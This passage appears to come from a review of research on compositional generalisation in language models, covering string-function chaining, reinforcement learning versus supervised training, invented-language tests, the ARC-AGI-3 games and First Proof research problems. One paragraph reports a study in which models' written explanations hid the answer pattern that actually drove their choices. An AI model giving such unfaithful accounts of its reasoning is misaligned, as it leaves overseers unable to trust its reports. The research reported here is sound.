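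A shortfall can therefore mean that the model fails at a step on unfamiliar inputs, skips or reorders steps, or doesn't recognise that the steps belong together. Researchers can narrow this down by giving the model the correct result of the first step and asking it to do only the next step.

In 2024, Vedant Shah and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real mathematics. They used language models to list the skills behind the MATH benchmark and to draft problems that each needed two of them, and people checked and corrected the drafts. On the resulting set, MATH², models scored roughly the square of their MATH scores, which matches the pq rule when p equals q. A model that scored 70% on MATH would be expected to score about 49% on MATH². The agreement is only suggestive, since many MATH problems already need several skills. The researchers also did not control the models' training data,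 so a pairing that looked unusual to them may have been common in that data.

### From single functions to pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled both the skills and the combinations. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names and taught all of them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model first worked out solutions while it could see each function's definition. The researchers then deleted the definitions and trained the model on the correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each function did.

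They then divided the functions into two sets. Copies of the model practised with functions from one set and took the test on functions from the other, so they had never practised any of the tested combinations. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depended only on the final string. Another copy had supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce correct written solutions word by word. These are the results on the held-out functions, in per cent:

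| Practice after learning the functions | One function | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | About 90 | Below 25 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | – | 64 | 27 | About 15 |
| Supervised training, pairs | – | 15 | At most 2.6 | – |

A model that gets single functions right 90% of the time should solve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. The copy that practised only single functions stayed below 25%, so most of its failures came from combining the functions or from using them on unfamiliar strings. Reinforcement learning on pairs removed much of the shortfall, raising the score to 64%, the result expected if each function worked 80% of the time. At that rate the model should solve 51% of problems with three functions, but it solved only 27%, so adding a third function lowered accuracy more than the score on pairs would predict.

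The test pairs were new to the model, so this is novel composition. But the model had practised the general procedure of working out the inner function and passing the result to the outer one, which makes it similar to Hatano and Inagaki's readers of unfamiliar kanji compounds. Notation such as func_11(func_20(kqz)) also specifies which functions to combine and in what order, whereas someone facing the problem about multiples of 3 has to work out which methods to join.

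In Countdown, a number puzzle, the solver must choose how to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the single steps of Countdown, then gave it practice at combining string functions but none at combining Countdown steps. The model then solved 35% of Countdown problems at the three-step level, so it had learned something more general from the string practice than a routine for strings.

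### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the same functions to examine what each kind of training contributes. They added ten ways of routing results, so that a function might receive the previous result, an earlier one or two joined together. One model had supervised training on combinations of all the functions. Another had supervised training that left out four functions. Both then had reinforcement learning with the full set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "new" combinations are those that appeared in neither stage:

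| Training | Practised pairs | New pairs | Practised triples | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all functions | 91 | 30 | 83 | 22 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 99 | 67 | 98 | 55 |
| Supervised, four functions missing | 90 | 24 | 84 | 15 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 99 | 52 | 96 | 36 |

After reinforcement learning, both models solved 99% of practised pairs, but one solved 67% of new pairs and the other 52%. A test made only of practised pairs would have ranked them equal. The matched-control design is meant to detect this kind of difference, and here the researchers know what caused it because they chose how the models' training differed. The one weakness of the match is that both scores on practised pairs are close to the maximum.

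Reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 points on practised pairs and by 37 on new pairs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised training, because the reinforcement learning was added to it, which gave the models more practice in total. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues held the amount of reinforcement learning constant by giving two copies of a supervised model 300 steps each. On new chains of four functions, the score rose from 4.8% to 14.8% after practice on single functions and to 42.6% after practice on triples. However, a problem with three functions still gives more practice than a problem with one.

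Models scored highest on new skill combinations when the supervised and reinforcement learning stages used entirely different combinations, and lowest when reinforcement learning only repeated those from the supervised stage. The overlap between stages made almost no difference to scores on practised combinations.

### Why reward needs an occasional success

Critics of reinforcement learning argue that it only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. They point out that a trained model's advantage shrinks when the untrained one gets many attempts at each problem. Yuan and colleagues reply that this happens on problems the untrained model can already solve. On their hardest combinations of skills, the untrained model rarely succeeded even with many attempts, and the gain from training remained.

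Kong and colleagues use arithmetic to show how reward makes a useful step more common. Suppose the step appears in 10% of a model's attempts, and that attempts with it succeed half the time while attempts without it succeed 5% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. Of the successful attempts, 0.05/0.095, or 53%, contain the step, so training on them makes it far more common. If the step never appears, training cannot reward it and its share stays at zero.

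This may explain why experiments disagree. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. The model improved substantially if its supervised training had included some two-part problems. Without them it did not improve at all, even though it could do the separate parts. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. But Yuan and colleagues' model, Llama, already solved about 5% of three-function problems before it was trained on pairs, and it had surely seen nested function calls in ordinary computer code. Some of its attempts therefore succeeded and could be rewarded.

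In an extreme case, Shin and colleagues trained a small model on chains of one or two string operations and then rewarded it for solving chains of five. It never produced a correct answer, and so never received a reward, even with twice the usual number of attempts. They then had the model answer each operation separately, assembled the results into full solutions, and trained it briefly on those. Reinforcement learning worked after that, even though only 77% of the assembled solutions were correct.

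Occasional successes don't explain every disagreement. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained models to write programs from known parts. They found that supervised training taught the models to combine the parts, provided the examples allowed no shortcut. Training on ten times as many examples that did allow a shortcut had no effect. Reinforcement learning maintained the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, however, studied a model whose earlier training data was fully known, and reports that reinforcement learning led it to solve problems it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. Carrying out a stated chain of operations is a different task from finding a suitable program, and reinforcement learning may help more with one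 than the other.

### Reading the method from written solutions

A final answer shows whether a combination of skills worked, but not how the model reached the answer. Kong and colleagues therefore examined the solutions, or traces, that two published models wrote for 643 mathematics problems. They treated Qwen3-4B as the supervised model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 as the one trained by reinforcement learning. Another language model listed basic skills, such as setting up an equation or splitting a problem into cases, and converted each trace into a sequence of these skills.

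Long sequences of skills were relatively more common in the supervised model's traces, while the other model used a greater variety of sequences of two or three skills. Kong and colleagues interpret the long sequences as fixed templates and the short ones as parts that the model can rearrange. This comparison fits their string experiments but is much weaker evidence, because they did not train the two models, which may differ in many other ways. A model that writes longer solutions will also tend to produce more distinct pairs of steps. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since the two models had a similar variety of longer sequences. The skill labels are also uncertain, because a different labelling model might divide the same solution into different skills.

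Combinations are easier to see in Countdown, because each answer is an expression with a visible structure. Both (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 and 3 + 5 × (7 − 2) = 28 use three operations, but the first joins two separate results while the second builds a single chain. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew such expressions as trees and recorded which shapes a model mastered during reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve problems with more numbers than it had practised on, and it also produced tree shapes that were new to it. Recording the shapes let the researchers distinguish a new combination from a longer problem. The model mastered shallow, balanced trees earlier in training than deep, lopsided ones. It remained unreliable on chains like the one for 28, where the later part has to be worked out before the earlier part.

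Even a tree shows only the model's final solution, not whether the model found it by insight or by trying many possibilities. Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A for the next question, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

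Researchers can check whether a model uses an intermediate result in its trace by changing that result. If the model has written that the hyphenated string is k-q-z, researchers can replace the string with k-z-q and let the model continue. A final answer of -z-qk would show that the model uses the intermediate result. If the model still answers -q-zk, it probably reached the answer some other way.

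### Correct parts and a wrong whole

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clear failure to combine known skills. The study tested a small network trained on many tiny invented languages, where examples in the prompt were the only guide to each new language's rules. The network scored 95.2% on the standard test of this ability.

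One of the rules, f, reverses the order, and another, g, keeps it. The researchers tested the network on the chain fgf and, separately, on its inner and outer parts, supplying the correct inner result for the outer part. The network got both parts right in 98.8% of cases but never got the whole chain right. For gfg, it got both parts right every time and the whole chain right 2.6% of the time. This comparison requires no assumption about independence, because the researchers tested the parts and the whole on the same items. In about 80% of its answers to fgf, the network gave the result of fff, a chain that repeats one rule and that it could work out perfectly.

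The same network scored 95%, about the same as on familiar rules, when the researchers joined the left side of one known type of rule to the right side of another. Willkomm and colleagues call this recombination without composition. The network can put new material into a familiar structure, but can't reliably feed the result of one rule into another. It also has to answer at once, whereas a chatbot can write out the inner result before continuing. Doing so splits the chain into two separate questions, both of which the network could answer.

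Shin and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in a more practical task. They trained Qwen3.5-2B to write Bash commands, which are short instructions for processing text. For example, one command keeps the first five lines of a file, and another sorts lines in reverse order. A pipeline passes the output of one command to the next. The model learned 119 commands individually and kept practising them, but the researchers left 30 of them out of all pipeline practice. They built the pipeline exercises by joining the model's own answers for the separate steps, without using reference solutions.

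The model solved 88% of pipelines of two to six commands when it had practised every command in pipelines, 73% when one command was new to pipelines, and 46% when all of them were. It had learned the held-out commands individually, so the drop suggests that learning a command alone does not fully prepare the model to use it in a pipeline. Part of the drop could also come from the 30 held-out commands being harder to connect.

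### Tasks that need a missing skill

The failures described so far involve skills the model already has, but He et al. also tested tasks that need a skill training never covered. They used data structures, which are standard ways for programs to organise information, and compared reinforcement learning on single operations with reinforcement learning on sequences of operations.

Practice on sequences of operations improved performance on both sequences and single operations, while practice on single operations helped with those but transferred poorly to sequences. The difference was largest on a task that splits a list into parts, processes each part and merges the results. All the models could do the separate operations almost perfectly, but the scores of those that had practised only single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. He and colleagues saw the same pattern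 in a small trial where a model had to call software tools, with 300 training examples for each kind of practice.

To test the effect of a missing skill, the researchers trained a model to build binary search trees, which sort numbers by sending smaller ones to the left and larger ones to the right. They then asked it to build k-d trees, which organise points with two coordinates, by dividing the points along one coordinate at a time. The model had not practised this step. Training on binary search trees raised its k-d tree score only slightly, whereas direct training on k-d trees raised it much more. The practice also helped only modestly when the researchers presented the familiar tree problem as a story about booking clinic appointments, where the model had to recognise the tree in the story.

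These results limit what success on held-out combinations can show. A model may become good at combining the methods it has but still be poor at inventing new ones, which is also part of adaptive expertise.

### Harder problems, new combinations and new approaches

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of novelty that are usually combined in one benchmark score. A problem may be a harder version of a familiar one, combine skills that the model practised separately, or need a different approach because the familiar one fails or becomes far too slow.

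Their example of a new approach is a counting problem. In training, the model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by going through the cases. The test problem might instead give it four each of c, a and b. Going through the cases is now tedious, but the model can take all 3⁵ = 243 five-letter words that use only these letters and subtract the three that would need five copies of one letter, which leaves 240.

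Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems in each experiment. On harder versions of familiar problems, the gains were often large but uneven. Accuracy on logic grids rose by 61 points at the practised level of difficulty and 53 points above it, while in geometry the gains were 31 and 8. On problems that combined two skills in a new way, the model usually gained little, even after it had become good at both. On problems that needed a new approach, it often scored zero. It gained 10 points on one set of these problems, but its written solutions showed that it was still using the old method, which happened to work on a few of them.

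The poor results on combinations seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who point out that OMEGA's training included no combined problems. Their own model also did badly after practice on single functions. OMEGA's combinations are also harder to recognise. In one, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. The solver has to see that the idea of a common divisor applies to polynomials as well as numbers, so running one practised procedure after the other isn't enough. The pq rule leaves out this extra step, so a score below pq would be unsurprising even for a model that could combine procedures.

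### Reward and safe routines

Hatano and Inagaki suspected that people who expect a reward for the right result keep to the conventional method, and they counted this among three factors behind routine expertise. One of OMEGA's results looks like a parallel. A model had to find the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent rows in a table of numbers. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 70% of the problems designed to need a new approach. Afterwards, its score on those problems fell by 30 percentage points, while its score on familiar problems rose by 56. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reward had strengthened a method that worked on the training problems.

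The parallel doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning in general. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with rewards was much better at new combinations than one trained to copy correct solutions. Rewarding the model for pairs of functions produced a good deal of this ability, while rewarding it for single functions produced little.

Reward also affects people and models differently. People can play safe because they know a reward is coming. In reinforcement learning, reward determines how training adjusts a model's parameters after the model has made varied attempts. Successful attempts become more likely, so training can reinforce an unconventional method as well as a safe one. It can also make attempts more alike as the successful ones take over, and Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found this loss of variety. The result resembles playing safe, but it can happen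 without the model expecting a reward.

Supervised training is also not equivalent to learning without reward, because the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. A more direct test of Hatano and Inagaki's idea would vary how much training favours the standard solution over other correct ones, while keeping the problems and the amount of practice the same.

### From small tasks to frontier models

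Most of these experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, a few dozen invented functions and brief training. The strongest models of late 2026 have been trained far more, including on problems that combine many skills, so we can't estimate how they would do from a score of 27% on chains of three string functions. Sun and colleagues also tested leading models from early 2025, whose accuracy fell to nearly zero on the most complex problems, but those models are too old to be a good guide to current ones.

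Some evidence suggests that practising combinations helps beyond toy tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers linked existing problems so that the answer to one supplied a value needed in the next. They trained models of four sizes by reinforcement learning on linked pairs and compared them with models trained on the original, separate problems. On chains of three, practice on pairs raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for the 30-billion-parameter model. The gain was smallest, from 70% to 80%, for the 14-billion-parameter model, which had the highest score without such practice. Scores on standard tests also rose. But 30 billion parameters is small for a leading model, and linking problems by their answers is a fairly mechanical way to combine them.

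The small experiments are more useful for showing what can happen than for predicting how often it happens. Kong and colleagues' two models show that equal scores on familiar pairs can hide a real difference in the ability to combine skills. They don't show whether two frontier models with equal benchmark scores differ in the same way. Outsiders can't find out by copying these experiments, because they don't know which combinations the frontier models have already been trained on.

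## Tests that supply something new to learn

Evaluators who don't know what a model has practised can invent a rule, language or game that it can't have practised, then teach it to the model during the test. Like the worked example that Schwartz and Martin put in half of their test papers, this new material lets evaluators measure preparation for future learning rather than stored knowledge.

The model's parameters stay fixed during such a test, so it learns only in the sense that the text in its context changes what it can do. Researchers call this in-context learning. What the model works out is lost when the conversation ends unless some software saves it.

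A textbook example would be much less useful as the new material. Standardised scores appear many times in current models' training data, so a worked example would hardly change their results. A weaker model might do better with the example, but perhaps only because it helped the model use a procedure it had already partly learned.

Suppose instead that a test defines blen(a, b) as 2a + b − 1. A model given this definition can work out that blen(4, 7) is 14, while a model without it can only guess, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the definition. A harder problem is to find the number x for which blen(x, x) equals 20. The solver has to set up the equation 3x − 1 = 20, which gives x = 7. This takes familiar algebra as well as the new rule, and every invented test relies on some old knowledge in this way.

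### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to models in ordinary English, without examples of correct output. Critics coined the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a program that strings words together by statistical association. To test the strongest form of this criticism, the researchers gave the languages features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so that familiar word patterns would often lead a model to the wrong output.

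They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. Llama was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model responded to each task 50 times, with slight variations in the wording of most prompts.

One group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the first condition, the model wrote an ordinary story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the story that were on the rare list, in per cent:

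| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list shown | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The second condition shows that the models other than Llama were not just copying letters from the prompt. Llama's stories in the new language did not differ reliably from those it wrote after merely seeing the list. A perfect story could score well below 100%, because a word built from the pairs qz and jx also contains the pair zj, which does not have to be on the list.

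In another group of tasks, models had to add a second verb to each verb and mark the added one with the ending -qw. One version also stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning. All five models produced double verbs and chose less similar ones in that version. Because only the second verb in each pair takes the ending, about half of a model's verbs should end in -qw, but only some of the models achieved this.

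The hardest tasks required translations that combined several rules about vocabulary, word endings and word order. On the easier of the two languages used for these tasks, every model's output was closer to the answer key than random strings were, and some models produced exact matches. The other language used no characters from the prompt, so copying could not help. Only some models beat random strings on it, but there were again exact matches. Exact matches are much better evidence than beating random strings, because a translation that gets only a few of the rules right will also beat random strings.

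Zimmerman and colleagues also looked for signs that the languages had appeared in the models' training data. They searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated texts.

They conclude that the models show "meaning-mediated abstraction", that is, a model represents something of what an instruction means and can use it even when familiar word patterns favor a different response. They present this as proof that such abstraction exists, and do not claim that the models understand language as people do. The evidence is enough to support that limited conclusion. But the very small p-values come mostly from repeating the same few tasks, so they are much better evidence of how reliably a model handles these five invented languages than of how it would handle a new one.

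Following a stated rule also falls short of adaptive expertise. Like Hatano and Inagaki's readers of unfamiliar kanji compounds, the models may have relied on well-practised ways of combining parts. Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately kept their languages close to skills that a model could have learned from real languages, such as joining word parts and rearranging words. A better test of understanding would change one rule halfway through, or have the model identify which of two strange sentences breaks the rules and explain why.

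### Combining skills shown in the prompt

A prompt can also show a model examples of two skills separately and then give it a task that needs both. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with twelve open models and nine combined tasks, using symbols whose meaning the models had to infer from examples.

In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash after two words means "swap them", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The question might then be "* Rich Humble #", for which the correct answer is "Proud Poor". The models had already learned about opposites and word order. The new parts were the link between each symbol and its operation, and the use of both symbols together.

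The researchers gave the models between 2 and 30 examples of each simple skill and between 0 and 10 examples of the combination, in random order. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the simple skills usually made the models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of simple-skill examples rose from 2 to 30.

The models often went wrong by carrying out only one of the operations, for instance answering "Poor Proud", which has the opposites but not the swap. This happened more often when the prompt contained more examples of opposites. The models seemed to match the question to whichever examples were common and looked similar. Templates work the same way, but these came from the prompt instead of from training.

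A further experiment supports this reading. When the researchers replaced the symbols in the combined examples and the question with a different symbol, the number of simple examples made almost no difference. The models had been matching mainly on the symbols. Examples with written intermediate steps didn't reliably help, because a model could attach a skill to the wrong step. The models did better when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a combined problem with a step missing and marked the gap. This showed the model where each skill belonged, which it had failed to work out alone.

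Schwartz and Martin's practice group had a similar difficulty with the worked example. But the twelve models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the result is more a warning to test designers that examples added to a prompt may distract a model than a finding about current models.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games that come without stated rules. Players have to find out what each control does, and even what counts as winning, by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a small studio designed the games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't matter.

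The designers allowed only ideas that people have without schooling, such as objects that persist, gravity and things that pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. They also tested the games with random play, aiming for it to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The opening levels, which serve as tutorials, could be easier.

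Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player who finishes a game has learned several rules and combined them in one session. If the rules really are unfamiliar, this is a more demanding form of novel composition than chaining string functions, because nobody tells the player which rules to combine.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

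If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by using fewer actions than people, but this can't make up for levels it fails to finish. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many actions as people on those three, it would score 10%.

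### The human comparison

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. The human figure for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up or ran out of time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the others.

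When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in one run the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish but must send to the developers' servers for testing.

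GPT-6 Astra's notes partly show how it played. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned, in a shorthand it made up for the game. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Changing a method when a new constraint appears is one of Hatano and Inagaki's signs of understanding. The notes are better evidence of this than the score, though they come from a few selected games.

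### The software around the model

A model can't play a game by itself. Other software, called a harness, has to pass it each screen, send back its move and decide how much of the earlier conversation it can still see. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. Its alternative, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The difference is very large:

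| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the two newer models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on December 4. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. The harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew long. With both settings changed, the same model scored 38.3%, so much of its apparent inability to learn was due to forgetting. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are available to all customers, weren't developed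 for ARC-AGI-3, and are reported by testers.

Memory may matter even more than the amount of reasoning. Across reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

Some harnesses give the model a method as well as a memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. They scored 99% on the public games in July, when the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.8%. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with a second model and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat. More importantly, people had supplied the strategy of forming and testing a hypothesis, and a test of adaptive expertise should measure,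 among other things, whether a model will do that unprompted.

The foundation's own trials show how narrow such help can be. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game without a special harness and 97.1% with it, but it scored 0% on another game both with and without the harness. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the screen well enough to play that game. Perception could still be a problem in other games, since models receive each screen as text while people see a picture.

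### When the format becomes familiar

Invented material stops being new once a model has trained on similar material. The foundation learned this from its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are secret. But a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on those it solves correctly. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention colours or the name of the benchmark.

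ARC-AGI-3 is better protected, because its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. Even so, developers have had the public games since March and could have trained models on many imitations of them. The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months may therefore come from an unknown mix of better learning, better memory and practice at this kind of game.

A leak of the semi-private games is a less likely explanation. The annual competition uses another 55 games, which the foundation shares with very few partners, and entries run without internet access. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. The entry had no training on the test games. It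 tried short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Systems much weaker than GPT-6.2 can evidently learn most of these games as they play, although people built these systems specifically for the competition.

A low action count is similarly ambiguous. A player who needs few moves may learn quickly from each one, or may recognise a familiar kind of puzzle on the first screen and have little to learn. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the human testers could have either explanation, because the model has read about far more games than any tester has played.

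Two models in the foundation's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, form the kind of matched pair that education researchers might compare. Both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Similar performance on a familiar format did not predict similar performance on the games. But the results table does not give the harness for each score, and the harness alone made a difference of 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The gap might also come from one model's better memory for long conversations or from practice on similar games.

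### Scores without the learning material

A high score on its own doesn't measure learning, since the model might have done as well without the new material. The three tests differ in how well they rule this out.

Zimmerman and colleagues' story tasks come closest to a proper control, because the models wrote stories with and without the list of letter pairs. However, the instructions also changed. Models in the control conditions were asked for ordinary English, so the comparison rules out echoing but does not show what a model would write if told to use the new language but given no description of it. For the translations, the random strings show what chance would produce, not what the model would produce without the rules. The model would almost certainly fail without them, which is the great advantage of invented material, but running the condition would take little effort.

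Liu and colleagues varied the amount of material more thoroughly. Some prompts had no examples of the combination, and a further experiment removed all the examples of one skill. The main experiment always included at least two examples of each skill, so it shows the effect of adding more examples but not the effect of having any at all.

ARC-AGI-3 has no condition without the learning material, and it would be hard to create one, since a player learns by playing. Random play gives a baseline for how well a player could do by luck, but not by prior knowledge. The change of harness removes some of what a model has learned, but also its plans for the next few moves, so the drop in score reflects both losses. A cleaner comparison would start some models on the last level of a game and let others play through the earlier levels first. If both groups did equally well on the last level, the second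 group had learned nothing it needed from the earlier ones.

The foundation estimates learning in people by comparing the fewest actions anyone needed on a first attempt with the fewest needed by someone who already knows the rules. It treats the difference as the number of actions spent learning the rules. Making the same comparison for a model, with a second run in which the prompt explains the rules, would show how much of its play went into discovering them.

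All the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so a player has to find out how each game works but never has to decide what would be worth making. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

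## AI solutions to open research problems

The simplest explanation for a high benchmark score is that the model had already seen the answers, but a model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. It may still solve an open problem with familiar methods. A proof of a new theorem may use only textbook techniques, and the training data may contain an equivalent result that nobody has noticed. Two useful questions about a model's solution are how closely related its methods already were and how much people helped to combine them.

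### First Proof

Mathematicians often solve a problem months before they publish the solution. First Proof, a project led by Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, tests AI systems on such problems before the solutions are published. *First Proof* (2026) describes the first round, for which the organisers chose questions that had come up in their own research and whose answers had never been posted online. In February they released ten of these and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try them for a week, but nobody formally graded the attempts or checked how much people had helped the AI systems. OpenAI acknowledges in its *First Proof submissions* that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

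*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), published in June, describes a stricter test. Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and agreed not to discuss it with any AI system that might keep the data. Contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. The organisers then tried the problems on several models. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems.

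The organisers ran four systems for up to 24 hours each, without human help. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised solutions, with two or three assigned to each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
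| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton's Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Technical faults cost ProofCouncil its answer to one problem and disrupted Momus's run. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems.

Nature reported that this was the first formally graded test to use research-level problems that were absent from training data. But closely related work could still be in print. In 2025, the geometer Richard Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the education studies) published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His First Proof problem replaced the paper with triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others, so the published theorem no longer applied. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof to the new setting, and two of them kept his labels. Adapting a method to a new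 constraint is a sign of understanding, but the systems probably got the whole method from a single paper.

ProofCouncil combined methods more independently on a problem about heat spreading along a rod, subject to random disturbances and a very irregular push. The task was to decide whether the system could have more than one stable long-run pattern of behaviour. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the contributors, had written in advance that the push was too irregular for several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem. ProofCouncil controlled the effect of the push with a newer tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, which let it apply Girsanov's theorem after all. The contributors had also used the sewing lemma, but differently. All three referees called the AI proof essentially flawless, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the contributors' own.

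ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone failed on the same problem, and so did the UCLA system built on it. The three systems had nearly the same stored knowledge, although ProofCouncil also used other models to some extent. The successful combination therefore depended on how the software used the model, or on luck, since each system had only one run. The UCLA system failed despite spending $642 on the problem, compared with ProofCouncil's $313.

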